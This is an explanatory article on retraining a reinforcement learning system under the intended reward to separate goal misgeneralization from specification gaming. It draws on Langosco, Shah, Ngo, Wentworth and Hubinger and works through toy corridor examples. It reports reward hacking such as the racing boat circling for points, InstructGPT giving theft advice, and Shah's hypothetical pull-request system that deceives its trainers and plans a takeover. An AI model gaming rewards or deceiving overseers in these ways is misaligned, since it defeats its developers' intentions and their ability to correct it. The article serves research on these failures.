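# Retraining under the intended reward as a test for goal misgeneralization

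## What does it mean to retrain a system under the intended reward?

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a system that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. It is easy to confuse with specification gaming (also called reward hacking), in which a system scores well on a flawed reward by doing something its designers did not want. In both cases an observer sees a capable system doing the wrong thing. Retraining under the intended reward is a proposed way to tell them apart. The developers train the system again with the reward they meant to use, keep everything else the same, and see whether the failure persists.

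### Policies, episodes and rewards

The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does. The system follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is a neural network. It might take in a game screen and output a move, or take in a chatbot's conversation so far and output more text. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, such as one level of a game.

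A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of an episode (a situation, an action and the situation that results). Training adjusts the network to raise the average total per episode. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe this as a search through policies for one that maximizes expected reward. Engineers can write the reward function by hand or train a second neural network to predict how a human would rate the behaviour.

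The *training distribution* is the set of situations that occur in training and how often each one occurs. *Deployment* is the system's use after training, when some situations will be new.

The test involves two rewards. The *training reward*, R, is the signal that trained the system. The *intended reward*, R\*, also called the correct reward, is the signal that would score behaviour the way the designers meant. R and R\* may be identical, or they may differ only in a few situations that nobody thought about.

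Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) draw a similar distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization* between three objectives. These are the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; the design objective, which they build into training; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system ends up doing. R is a design objective, and R\* is an attempt to turn the ideal objective into a usable signal.

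### Two ways to get the wrong behaviour

The standard example of specification gaming is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It was rewarded for its score in a racing game, and instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, scoring about 20 percent higher than human players. The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021). In training, the agent always found a coin at the right-hand end of its game levels. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

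The boat's reward function gave reward for circling, whereas the coin agent's gave reward only for getting the coin and so contained no such mistake. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization, meaning that several goals fit everything the system saw in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws much the same distinction, using the terms "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Researchers do not all define goal misgeneralization the same way, but most definitions contrast a bad reward with a bad generalization from a good one.

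A third possibility is incompetence. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trains alongside a partner that knows the order. When the researchers substitute a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent has misgeneralized its goal, and it follows the partner skilfully around the obstacles while collecting repeated penalties. When they instead turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence.

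Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook*, a set of Google DeepMind teaching exercises, classifies failures by whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system is acting competently towards a goal. If the data was incorrect and the system acts competently, the failure is specification gaming. If the data was correct, competent action means goal misgeneralization, and incompetent action means that the capabilities failed to generalize.

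The scheme works well when somebody can inspect the reward, which is often hard with large language models. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that few such questions came up in its fine-tuning, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. If so, this is goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, and they may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that the labelers had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, and a survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), uses a similar example to argue that the boundary between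 goal misgeneralization and wrong feedback can be vague.

### The procedure

The retraining test replaces the argument about what the reward was like with an experiment.

1. The investigators fix a set of test situations and a rule for what counts as a failure in them. The rule follows the designers' intention, whatever reward did the training.
2. Run A trains the system with R. Its failure rate, f_A, is the share of the test situations in which the resulting system fails.
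3. Run B starts from the same initial network and uses the same training situations, training length and settings, but with R\* in place of R. Its failure rate in the same test situations is f_B.
4. The investigators compare f_B with f_A.

Runs A and B form a *reward-only pair*. Neither run trains on the test situations. For the boat, R is the game's score and R\* would reward finishing the race quickly. Run B would therefore train a second boat on the same course with R\*.

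Suppose the system from run A fails in 180 of 200 test situations (f_A = 0.90), while the system from run B fails in only 4 (f_B = 0.02). Correcting the reward has then removed nearly all of the failures, and the usual interpretation is that R caused them, which makes this a case of specification gaming. OpenAI in effect predicted such a result for the boat when it conjectured that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

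If run B fails in 176 situations (f_B = 0.88), the failure persists after the reward is corrected. Any flaw in R was therefore not necessary for the failure, which is usually interpreted as goal misgeneralization. That interpretation also depends on how the second system fails. An agent that wanders about or gets stuck also fails often, so a high f_B alone is not evidence about the system's goals.

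The result can also fall in between. If f_B = 0.40, the corrected reward has removed more than half of the failures, and it would be odd to attribute them all to a single cause. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalize badly. In such a case, the difference f_A − f_B, here 0.50, is more informative than a label.

f_B can even be higher than f_A. Designers often adopt a flawed reward because the correct one is hard to learn from. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a "shaping" reward, which rewards the agent for progress toward the real objective, and says that in this case it changed which policy was best. Without shaping, an agent may rarely reach any outcome that is rewarded. Langosco and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that agents with limited experience or computation often do better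 on the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. A worse result in run B may therefore mean only that the second system learned less.

### What the answer is for

The label matters because the two failures call for different repairs. If the reward is at fault, the developers should change what they reward. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) attributes specification gaming to faulty feedback and describes the usual remedy in language models as fixing the training data so that the bad outcome is no longer rewarded. If the reward was already right, Shah and colleagues look to the rest of the training process, above all to a wider range of training situations. For the sphere agent, that would mean practice with many kinds of partner, including unreliable ones.

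A fix aimed at the wrong cause does little good. Training the boat on more racecourses would have done little as long as hitting targets earned more reward than finishing. The coin agent's reward was already correct, so defining "collects the coin" more carefully would not have helped. Shah and colleagues recommend making sure the scoring function is good before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization. This is sensible advice for a new system, but it helps less once a system has failed, because its developers still have to find out whether the scoring function was good.

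### A corridor with a coin

In a toy example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts each episode in cell 3 and moves one cell at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. A coin is always in cell 5 during training and in cell 1 at test.

There are two available reward functions: the *coin reward*, which gives 1 for touching the coin, and the *right-end reward*, which gives 1 for reaching cell 5. The designers want the agent to fetch the coin, so the coin reward is R\*. The table shows the score per episode of the policy "go right", with "go to the coin" for comparison.

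| Policy | Coin reward in training | Right-end reward in training | Coin reward at test | Right-end reward at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In training, "go right" is a perfect policy under both rewards. At test, it moves away from the coin and scores 0 under the coin reward, but still gets the full score under the right-end reward. The full right-end score shows that the agent still goes efficiently to the right end, whereas a score of 0 under the coin reward could also come from an agent that shuffles between cells 2 and 4 forever.

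Researchers also score larger agents under two rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains a simulated mouse to find cheese, then scores each finished policy a second time under a reward that gives 1 when the mouse first reaches the corner. No policy was trained on the corner reward. It was used only to measure what the mouse could still do in "distinguishing" levels, where the cheese is not in the corner, and the scores suggested that the policies had kept enough ability to pursue the corner.

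Suppose the designers mistakenly train with the right-end reward because a program can check a cell number more easily than contact with a coin. Run A produces "go right", which fails in every test episode, so f_A = 1. Run B replaces the right-end reward with the coin reward but leaves the corridor unchanged, with the coin in cell 5 throughout training. The table's two training columns are identical, which matters for predicting f_B.

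### What the test takes for granted

Anyone who runs this test assumes that they know R\*. In the corridor, R\* takes one line of code. Elsewhere, designers often settle for flawed rewards because it is difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what they want, as OpenAI observed of the boat. Bengio and colleagues go further and doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong conduct without listing every case. Run B needs an actual signal for every step of training, so an ideal in the designers' heads is not enough. The people who must supply that signal are often the ones who got R wrong.

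They also assume that they can change the reward and nothing else. This is easy to do in the code, but a game-playing agent usually produces its own training data by acting. If it earns different rewards early on, it may soon act differently and so meet different situations.

Finally, f_A and f_B each come from a single training run, and comparing them assumes that each run is typical. Training is partly random, starting with the network's initial values. Shah and colleagues list such random effects, along with the built-in biases of the network and the training method, among the factors that determine which of several equally well-scoring policies a run produces. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents from several random starting points and saw consistent behaviour, which suggests that chance had little effect on those agents. A developer with only one run of each kind still can't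 tell from that result how much of the gap between f_A and f_B is due to chance.

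## Does goal misgeneralization mean a failure that a correct reward would not have prevented?

Anyone who interprets a high f_B as goal misgeneralization is using the term for failures that a correct reward would not have prevented. The papers that introduced the term make a similar but weaker claim, that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues write that it "may lead to failure even if the reward function is perfectly specified". Shah and colleagues write that a system may pursue an undesired goal "even when the specification is correct". *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a summary for Google DeepMind's website, likewise presents it as one way unwanted goals may arise.

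These are claims about what can happen, so a single example, such as the coin agent, is enough to prove them. The retraining test is meant to determine whether one particular failure, which may have happened under a flawed reward, would still have happened under R\*. Knowing that such failures are possible doesn't settle that. Similarly, a doctor can know that people who never smoked can get lung cancer without knowing whether a particular smoker would have avoided it without cigarettes.

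### Who states the stronger claim?

Langosco and colleagues didn't need the stronger claim, because the coin agent's reward was already correct. Run B would have repeated run A. In their notation, R is both the reward the agent trains on and the "intended objective".

Their formal definition has two conditions, neither of which involves a second training run. The policy must get low reward in the test environment, and it must behave there more like an agent pursuing some reward than like a "device", a policy that isn't optimizing anything. To check the second condition, they calculate how probable the observed path is under a model of each kind. In a small grid world, the negative log-probability of a misgeneralizing path was 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model (lower means a better fit). For a path produced by a failure of capability, it was 72 under the agent model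 and 69 under the device model.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates the first condition as low reward under the *true* reward, and notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low". Using the true reward instead of the training reward R makes no difference in the coin game, but it can change whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization when R is flawed.

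More recent definitions also omit the counterfactual. Bengio and colleagues repeat the possibility claim, as does *The Veto Variable* (2026), which cites both original papers. Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further and argue that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee some deviation from the intended objective, however well it is specified. But their claim is about training in general and doesn't show how much the reward contributed to any particular failure.

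The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines it in terms of an agent that pursues the wrong goal on new distributions while remaining robustly capable there. The paper also explains why correct feedback may not be enough to prevent this. An agent trained on labels that are always correct could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal in training.

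*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) requires only that the specification be correct on the training distribution for a failure to count as goal misgeneralization. In its experiment, the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set is A, and the language model learns to choose answers by position. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, although its title uses the term "reward hacking".

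Other authors seem to assume the counterfactual without stating it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), for instance, reports the conjecture that InstructGPT's answers to questions about crime came from goal misgeneralization "rather than reward misspecification", which treats the two as competing causes. Ngo (2022) states the counterfactual most clearly in the forum post *Outer vs inner misalignment*, which attributes misaligned goals to the reward to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented them.

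### Three criteria and a case that divides them

These authors are using at least three criteria, and a "yes" to any one of them can earn a failure the name goal misgeneralization.

- The *feedback criterion*: were the rewards that the system received in training good ones?
- The *persistence criterion*: would the failure persist if the developers corrected those rewards?
- The *score criterion*: would the behaviour score badly under R in the new situation?

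The three give the same result for the coin agent and are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, suppose the designers of the corridor from the previous section train with the right-end reward by mistake. The coin is in cell 5 in 99 of every 100 training episodes and in cell 1 in the other. The trained agent always goes right, so when the coin is in cell 1 at test, the agent walks away from it.

Some of the feedback was bad, because once in every hundred episodes the agent walked away from the coin and collected the full reward. This is specification gaming under the feedback criterion. It is also specification gaming under the score criterion, since going right still earns 1 at test under the right-end reward.

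Now the designers retrain with the coin reward. "Go right" averages 0.99 per training episode and "go to the coin" averages 1.00, a difference that may well be too small to affect what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the cheese's position within a region in the corner of a simulated mouse's maze. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. So suppose the second agent also goes right. The failure has then persisted, so it counts as goal misgeneralization under the persistence criterion.

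If the coin is in cell 5 in every training episode, the feedback criterion changes sides.

| Criterion | Coin in cell 1 once per 100 training episodes | Coin always in cell 5 in training |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Some was bad: specification gaming | All was good: goal misgeneralization |
| Persistence | Persists, by supposition: goal misgeneralization | Persists: goal misgeneralization |
| Score | Full reward at test: specification gaming | Full reward at test: specification gaming |

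The three criteria have different uses. If a failure meets the persistence criterion, changing the reward alone won't repair the agent. Designers can use the feedback criterion to check whether the rewards they have already given contain mistakes. The score criterion matters if they plan to continue training in the new situations, because the right-end reward would then reinforce the failure.

The score criterion is also the hardest to apply outside toy examples. It requires a value for R in situations where nobody may have defined one. Ngo points out that after a large change of environment, even human evaluators may have many reasonable ways to extend the original reward. A reward the agent never received also can't have shaped it. A low score alone doesn't settle whether a failure is goal misgeneralization, as *more examples of goal misgeneralization* notes in discussing InstructGPT.

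Showing that R and R\* differ is also not enough. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a standard definition on which a proxy reward is "hackable" if some policy scores strictly higher than another under the proxy but strictly lower under the true reward. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Skalse and colleagues that, if every stochastic policy is allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently can avoid this condition only if one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle, so showing that a reward is hackable does little to establish whether its flaw caused a particular failure.

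### Ngo's question about causes

Ngo starts from something like the score criterion. In a new environment, a policy may behave incompetently, behave well, misbehave competently with high reward, or misbehave competently with low reward. He calls misbehaviour with high reward *outer misalignment*, a fault in the reward, and misbehaviour with low reward *inner misalignment*, a fault in what the policy learned from the reward. He uses these terms as synonyms for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization, respectively.

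Because the original reward may have no clear value in a very different environment, Ngo then proposes Framing 1.5, which asks what caused the misbehaviour. The policy receives no further training in the test environment, so the causes must be the rewards it received earlier and its *inductive biases*, the biases built into the network and the training method. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were the primary cause and inner if inductive biases were. Ngo expects outer failures to be more common when the test environment resembles training and inner failures when it is very different.

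He admits that this classification is rough, since both factors contribute to everything a policy does. He suggests making it more precise by measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour, perhaps with techniques that trace an output to individual pieces of training data. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected pieces had a large effect, and clearly inner if strong biases would make the misbehaviour very difficult to prevent with any change of reward.

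This is close to the retraining test, but the test tries only one alternative reward, R\*, whereas Ngo's measure covers any change to the training rewards, including rewards that nobody would call the intended one. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023), a student's follow-up to Ngo's post, suggests that the coin agent might have generalized better with a bonus for reaching the coin quickly. I don't put much weight on this untested guess, but it illustrates how a failure can persist under the correct reward and still disappear under another.

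The measure also changes as training methods improve. Rewards currently depend on what a policy does, but Ngo mentions speculative proposals to reward or penalize activity inside the network as well. If these worked, developers could prevent more failures by changing the reward, so more failures would count as outer. He considers this an advantage because outer failures are easier to see and fix. Systems that keep learning after deployment raise a similar question of degree. For these systems, Ngo asks how quickly better rewards would have changed the policy's goals, and he accepts a spectrum instead of a cut-off at 10, 1,000 or 100,000 training steps.

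Sometimes a third cause is involved. *My preferred framings* discusses a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders exploited a glitch to throw away a ramp that the seekers needed. This is usually blamed on a faulty reward, but the glitch was in the game's physics, and fixing either the reward or the physics might have stopped the behaviour. A commenter objected that listing root causes doesn't divide the problem of building safe AI into solvable parts.

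### Shah's two stories about pull requests

Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, doubts that most failures can be sorted this way. He gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a short quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers merge the useful ones, and the system gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. Once deployed, the system builds farms where it forces people to merge useless changes all day.

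The second story is the same, except that the system realized during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers, and was already planning to take over the world. Most of the researchers called the first story outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the second inner misalignment. But the second story only adds information to the first, so the first can't be clearly outer misalignment if the second is clearly inner. This was an informal poll with quick answers, and Shah is less confident that researchers are confused when they have time to think.

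He considers three ways to categorize such failures. One, the *objective-based* approach, categorizes them by gaps between the ideal, design and revealed objectives, which requires stating the design objective. If it was "how well the request implements the feature, as a programmer judges it", both stories are inner failures. If it was "the probability that a programmer merges the request", the farms score well and the failures are outer. Both descriptions fit the training rewards and differ only in situations that did not occur in training.

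A *generalization-based* approach uses the feedback criterion, classifying a failure by whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad. This avoids speculation about unseen situations but still requires a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, both stories are inner failures. If it means rewarding good outputs produced for good reasons, the first story is ambiguous, and the second is an outer failure because the programmers rewarded deception.

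Shah's third option is Ngo's *root-cause* approach. Shah thinks it handles mixed cases better but is hard to make precise because there is often no single root cause.

The retraining test would have the same problem. If R\* scores only the pull requests, it gives the same rewards as R throughout training, so the failure should persist in both stories. If R\* also scores the system's reasons, it would penalize the deceptive requests in run B of the second story, and no one can predict what the system would learn.

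Shah concludes that researchers shouldn't try to place arbitrary failures on an outer-inner axis, though he thinks the boat and the coin agent are clear cases. He would still use the distinction for planning. Researchers would first decide what good feedback means and build a process that provides it, then look for new situations in which the system would act badly and fix its behavior there.

One reply to the quiz defended the distinction for training that judges only external behaviour. The commenter counted the failures in both stories as inner, because nobody can point to a moment in training when the system was rewarded for doing something the programmers didn't want. The commenter also thought that training on behaviour alone was almost certainly a terrible plan, and agreed that the terms stop being meaningful once feedback can also depend on the system's thoughts. Byrnes's definitions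 in *The technical alignment problem* suit this defence. Outer alignment means that the reward function agrees with what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the system's learned estimate of a plan's value agrees with the reward the plan would eventually bring.

Shah answered that the behavioural definition is coherent but not very useful for classifying failures, because most real failures are mixtures. Someone would have to decide how many pieces of bad feedback make a failure outer. The corridor with one bad episode in a hundred has this problem.

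### Does the training data belong to the objective?

All of these approaches treat the reward as separate from the situations in which the system trains. Wentworth (2020) rejects that separation in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, arguing that if training fully optimizes its objective, any failure to generalize is an outer alignment failure.

He starts from the optimal policy in training,

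π\* = argmax_π E_train[Σ_t r_t],

which is the policy with the highest expected total reward over the training distribution. Suppose that training produces a policy that behaves badly in deployment. If that policy is optimal in this sense, then the objective endorsed a bad policy, and the objective is at fault. If it isn't optimal, the training process failed to find something better. Inner failures are therefore always the result of imperfect optimization.

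Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, which "trained" humans for reproductive fitness in their ancestral environment. Birth control pills did not exist then, so a desire for them did not reduce fitness. He classifies modern birth control as an outer failure, because fitness in the old environment was a poor proxy for fitness in the new one. Masturbation is an inner failure, because it was always possible and presumably wasted some effort, so a fully optimized human would probably not do it.

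One objection in the discussion was that this makes practically every deployment problem an outer one, since no training environment can match the real world or simulate every danger. Wentworth replied that training only has to produce systems that cope with the changes that matter, not match deployment. He considered producing such systems part of the outer problem.

Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the inner-outer distinction, objected to the expectation in the formula. He meant the expectation to cover all data, including situations that never occur in training. Outer alignment then depends only on whether the reward function would encourage good behaviour in the limit of infinite data. Inner alignment depends on whether the trained model behaves well according to that reward. On this view, a system that behaves well in training in order to misbehave later is always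 an inner failure. Another commenter accepted most of this but preferred to consider every possible situation when judging the trained model rather than when judging the reward.

Wentworth and Hubinger would classify failures in the corridor differently. When the coin is always in cell 5, Wentworth would find an outer failure even under the coin reward, because "go right" is optimal in training. Hubinger would find an inner failure under the coin reward and an outer failure under the right-end reward, although the two training runs can produce exactly the same agent.

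Wentworth later added that much of the dispute was about definitions. Hubinger and Ngo were counting errors of generalization as inner failures, a division he thought was reasonable but misleadingly named. He restated his argument in their terms, saying that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee an aligned system. Retraining with R\* provides only outer alignment. If the coin is always in cell 5, the remaining failure is a generalization error. If the coin is in cell 1 once in every hundred episodes, run B missed a policy that would have done better in training, so the same walk to the right is also a failure of optimization.

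## Can reinforcement learning change the reward and hold everything else fixed?

In *on-policy training*, the current policy generates the data for the next update, which makes it hard to keep two runs matched in everything but reward. The two policies soon act differently, so investigators can't give both runs the same *visited transitions*, the steps that occur during a run, without giving up on-policy training.

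### Where the reward enters an update

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop for language models. The model samples responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The adjusted model then produces the next set of responses.

The usual way to make the adjustment is to follow the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters, θ, raises the average reward J fastest. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

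∇J(θ) = E[A(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π_θ.

Here x is a question from the training set D, y is the current policy's response, and E is the average over many pairs of x and y. ∇log π_θ(y | x) is the direction of change that makes y more probable. The *advantage*, A(x, y), measures how much better or worse y is than the policy's usual response, and it determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages y.

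The reward directly affects A, so the same response can get a different advantage if the investigators replace R with R\*. The reward also affects the data, because earlier rewards shaped θ, and θ determines which responses there are to score. In a game, the policy's actions also determine which situations it reaches. The multi-step formula in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (2019) therefore averages over both the situations the current policy visits and the actions it takes there.

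Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compare training under a proxy reward (R) and a "ground truth" reward (R\*) from the same starting policy. In their simplified model, an output's contribution to its own growth is proportional to π(y)A(y), its current probability times its advantage. An output that the policy almost never produces therefore has almost no influence, even if R scores it very inaccurately. They prove that if R and R\* differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, the two policies stay close for a given length of training. The probability threshold in the proof shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

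The same product can make a correct reward slow to learn from. If the starting policy produces a mediocre output more often than the best one, training under the ground truth can stall at the mediocre output for a very long time. A flawed reward that scores the mediocre output low can avoid this stall, so run B can also end up worse than run A for this reason. The proofs assume a single input and exact gradients, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does in practice.

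### Two updates in the corridor

The loop is simple enough to follow by hand in the five-cell corridor. The coin is in cell 5. The agent now makes a single choice in cell 3 and continues to the end it chose. It goes right with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ = 0, so p = 0.5.

The intended reward R\* gives 1 at the right end and 0 at the left. The designers made a mistake in R, which gives 1 at the right end and 2 at the left. In this version, the agent fails when it goes left.

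The average reward is p times the reward on the right plus (1 − p) times the reward on the left. Its gradient is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(r_right − r_left).

The difference in rewards is +1 under R\* and −1 under R, so the first gradient is 0.25 in run B and −0.25 in run A. With a step size of 4, one exact update moves θ to 1 in run B and −1 in run A. The probability of going right is then 0.73 in run B and 0.27 in run A.

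Both runs could have made that update from the same episodes, but their next batches differ. In 100 new episodes, run B's agent goes right about 73 times and run A's about 27 times. A second update gives p = 0.86 under R\* and 0.14 under R. Giving both runs the same seed doesn't keep their batches the same, because the same random number can now select a different action in each run.

Collecting data less often only delays the point at which two runs with different rewards start training on different data. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang and Chen, 2026) studies a version of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, that updates its source of data only once every S steps. Training is fully on-policy when S = 1, and a large S keeps the data source fixed for a long stage. Two runs that differ only in reward could share data throughout the first stage, but each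 policy would then generate its own data for the second.

### Total and direct effects

*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses scurvy to explain how researchers who study causation distinguish direct from total effects. A sailor's food affects his risk of scurvy through his vitamin C intake, the *mediator*. If an experimenter changes the food but keeps the vitamin C intake the same, any remaining effect on the risk is a *direct effect* of the food. The *total effect* also includes the effect of the food through vitamin C. In the retraining test, the reward corresponds to the food and the training data to the vitamin C.

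Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) formally defines total and natural direct effects. In the retraining test, the total effect of correcting the reward is the difference between a run under R and a run under R\*, each with the data it would naturally collect. The *natural direct effect* is the difference when the R\* run instead uses the data that would have occurred under R.

The corridor shows how much these can differ. Suppose an investigator can choose which run supplies the second batch and which reward scores it. The update multiplies each episode's reward by ∇log π for the chosen action and averages the results, without correcting for which policy collected the episode. The table shows the probability of going right after two updates.

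| Reward used in both updates | Second batch from run A (27% right) | Second batch from run B (73% right) |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| R\* | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In the ordinary on-policy runs, correcting the reward raises p from 0.14 to 0.86, which is the total effect. The direct effect depends on which run's data the investigator holds fixed. Correcting the reward raises p from 0.14 to 0.78 with run A's batch, but only from 0.64 to 0.86 with run B's.

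The 0.64 reflects run B's data as well as its reward. R gives more for going left, but most episodes in the batch went right. Each of those earned 1, and this simple update reinforces any action with a positive reward.

Investigators can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to episodes that the current policy is more likely to produce than the policy that collected them was. With exact averages, this restores 0.14 for R and 0.86 for R\* whichever batch they use. It works here because both batches contain both choices, but weighting can't recover an action or situation that is missing from the data.

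The retraining test measures the total effect. This is usually what developers want to know, because a system trained with R\* from the beginning would also have collected its data under R\*. OpenAI's racing boat, for example, presumably spent more of its training in the lagoon as circling began to earn more reward. Training a second boat on the first one's laps would leave out the correct reward's effect on which data the boat collects. The direct effect is narrower. It is the difference that correct scoring would have made to what the system learned from the same experiences.

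### Holding the data fixed

Investigators who want the direct effect can choose from several designs, all of which take data collection away from the system they are testing.

**Relabelling logged episodes.** The investigators save the transitions from run A, replace each reward with its value under R\*, and train a new policy on the log by *offline reinforcement learning*, which never acts in the environment during training. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) relabelled datasets this way in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but with deliberately wrong rewards (zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards).

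The log contains no outcomes for actions that run A never tried. Modern offline methods handle this with *pessimism*, which penalizes policies that are likely to reach situations the log doesn't cover. The result therefore depends on the penalty and the data's coverage as well as on R\*, and Li and colleagues found that the penalty and the data can produce good behaviour even under wrong rewards. If an agent trained on a relabelled log still fails, the penalty may have kept it close to what run A did.

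Developers often train language models on pairs of responses, with a label for the better one. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) can do this without sampling new responses, so replacing R with R\* means changing the labels wherever R\* prefers the other response.

This takes few resources, but a pair records only which response is better, not by how much. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for the right end and 0.9 for the left yields the same label as R\*, although it makes the right end only slightly better. If both responses are bad, the new label can only identify the less bad one. Clay and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods like DPO tend to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely, so good behaviour that is rare at the start may remain rare. Investigators could instead use the new labels to train a reward model and then train on-policy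 against it, but this restores the loop in which the policy generates its own training data.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated rollouts (recorded responses or episodes) from frozen language models and stored them with randomly assigned rewards. They then trained two checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training, on the same rollouts and rewards. For each source of rollouts, they ran 16 matched pairs, with 500 updates per run.

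Their experiment varied the checkpoint and kept the rewards the same, but investigators could use the same setup with one checkpoint and two rewards. The system would then never practise what it had just learned, so if R\* made a new strategy attractive, there would be no later rollouts in which the system could try that strategy and be rewarded for improving it.

An agent can do much worse when it learns without acting for itself, even if the reward is unchanged. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. An active agent played and learned as usual, while a passive agent with the same design but different initial weights learned from the same batches in the same order. The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents' preferred actions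 differed in more than 75 percent of situations on average.

In a stricter version, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on data from the original's play. The copy began with identical weights and near-optimal play, yet its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. Their preferred explanation is that a passive agent can overestimate an action's value indefinitely because it never tries the action and discovers the mistake. These agents learned to estimate the value of each action, so the effect may differ in size under policy-gradient training. Even so, a fixed-data comparison needs a control run that learns passively from the same data under R, because comparing a passive R\* run with the original on-policy run would mix the effect of the reward with the effect of passivity.

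### Which checkpoint should the new run start from?

For a game-playing agent, both runs usually start from a network with random weights. A language model usually begins reinforcement learning after *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text, and often after further training on example answers. Both runs then start from the checkpoint saved just before training with R began. Any tendency the model acquired in pretraining is present in both runs, and if it causes the failure, correcting R won't remove it.

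Restarting from random weights would mean repeating the pretraining too, which is useful only if the investigators suspect the pretraining itself. If R was one of several rewards used in sequence, they have to return to the checkpoint before R and also repeat the stages that followed R.

Continuing to train the failed model with R\* would save time, but a checkpoint's history affects what it can learn next, even when its current performance doesn't show this. Mao and colleagues report two checkpoints of the language model OLMo that both scored 3.5 percent on arithmetic problems. When trained with the same rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55 percent.

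A failed model may also have stopped producing the behaviour that R\* rewards. Clay and colleagues trained language models to avoid a particular film quotation, then rewarded them only for producing it exactly. The models never produced it, so they never received a reward and learned nothing. With partial credit for getting closer, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that a model almost never showed at first. Whether retraining under R\* can repair a failed model therefore depends partly on whether R\* rewards small improvements.

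### Goals that survive a second stage of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, directly studied how earlier goals affect later ones. They trained agents to reach an object in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, making 12 possible goals. The reward was +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

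They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, bringing the total to 108. Another 190 training sequences included *distractors*, objects that earn no reward, and brought the total to 298 agents.

At test, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. The 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek, made 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

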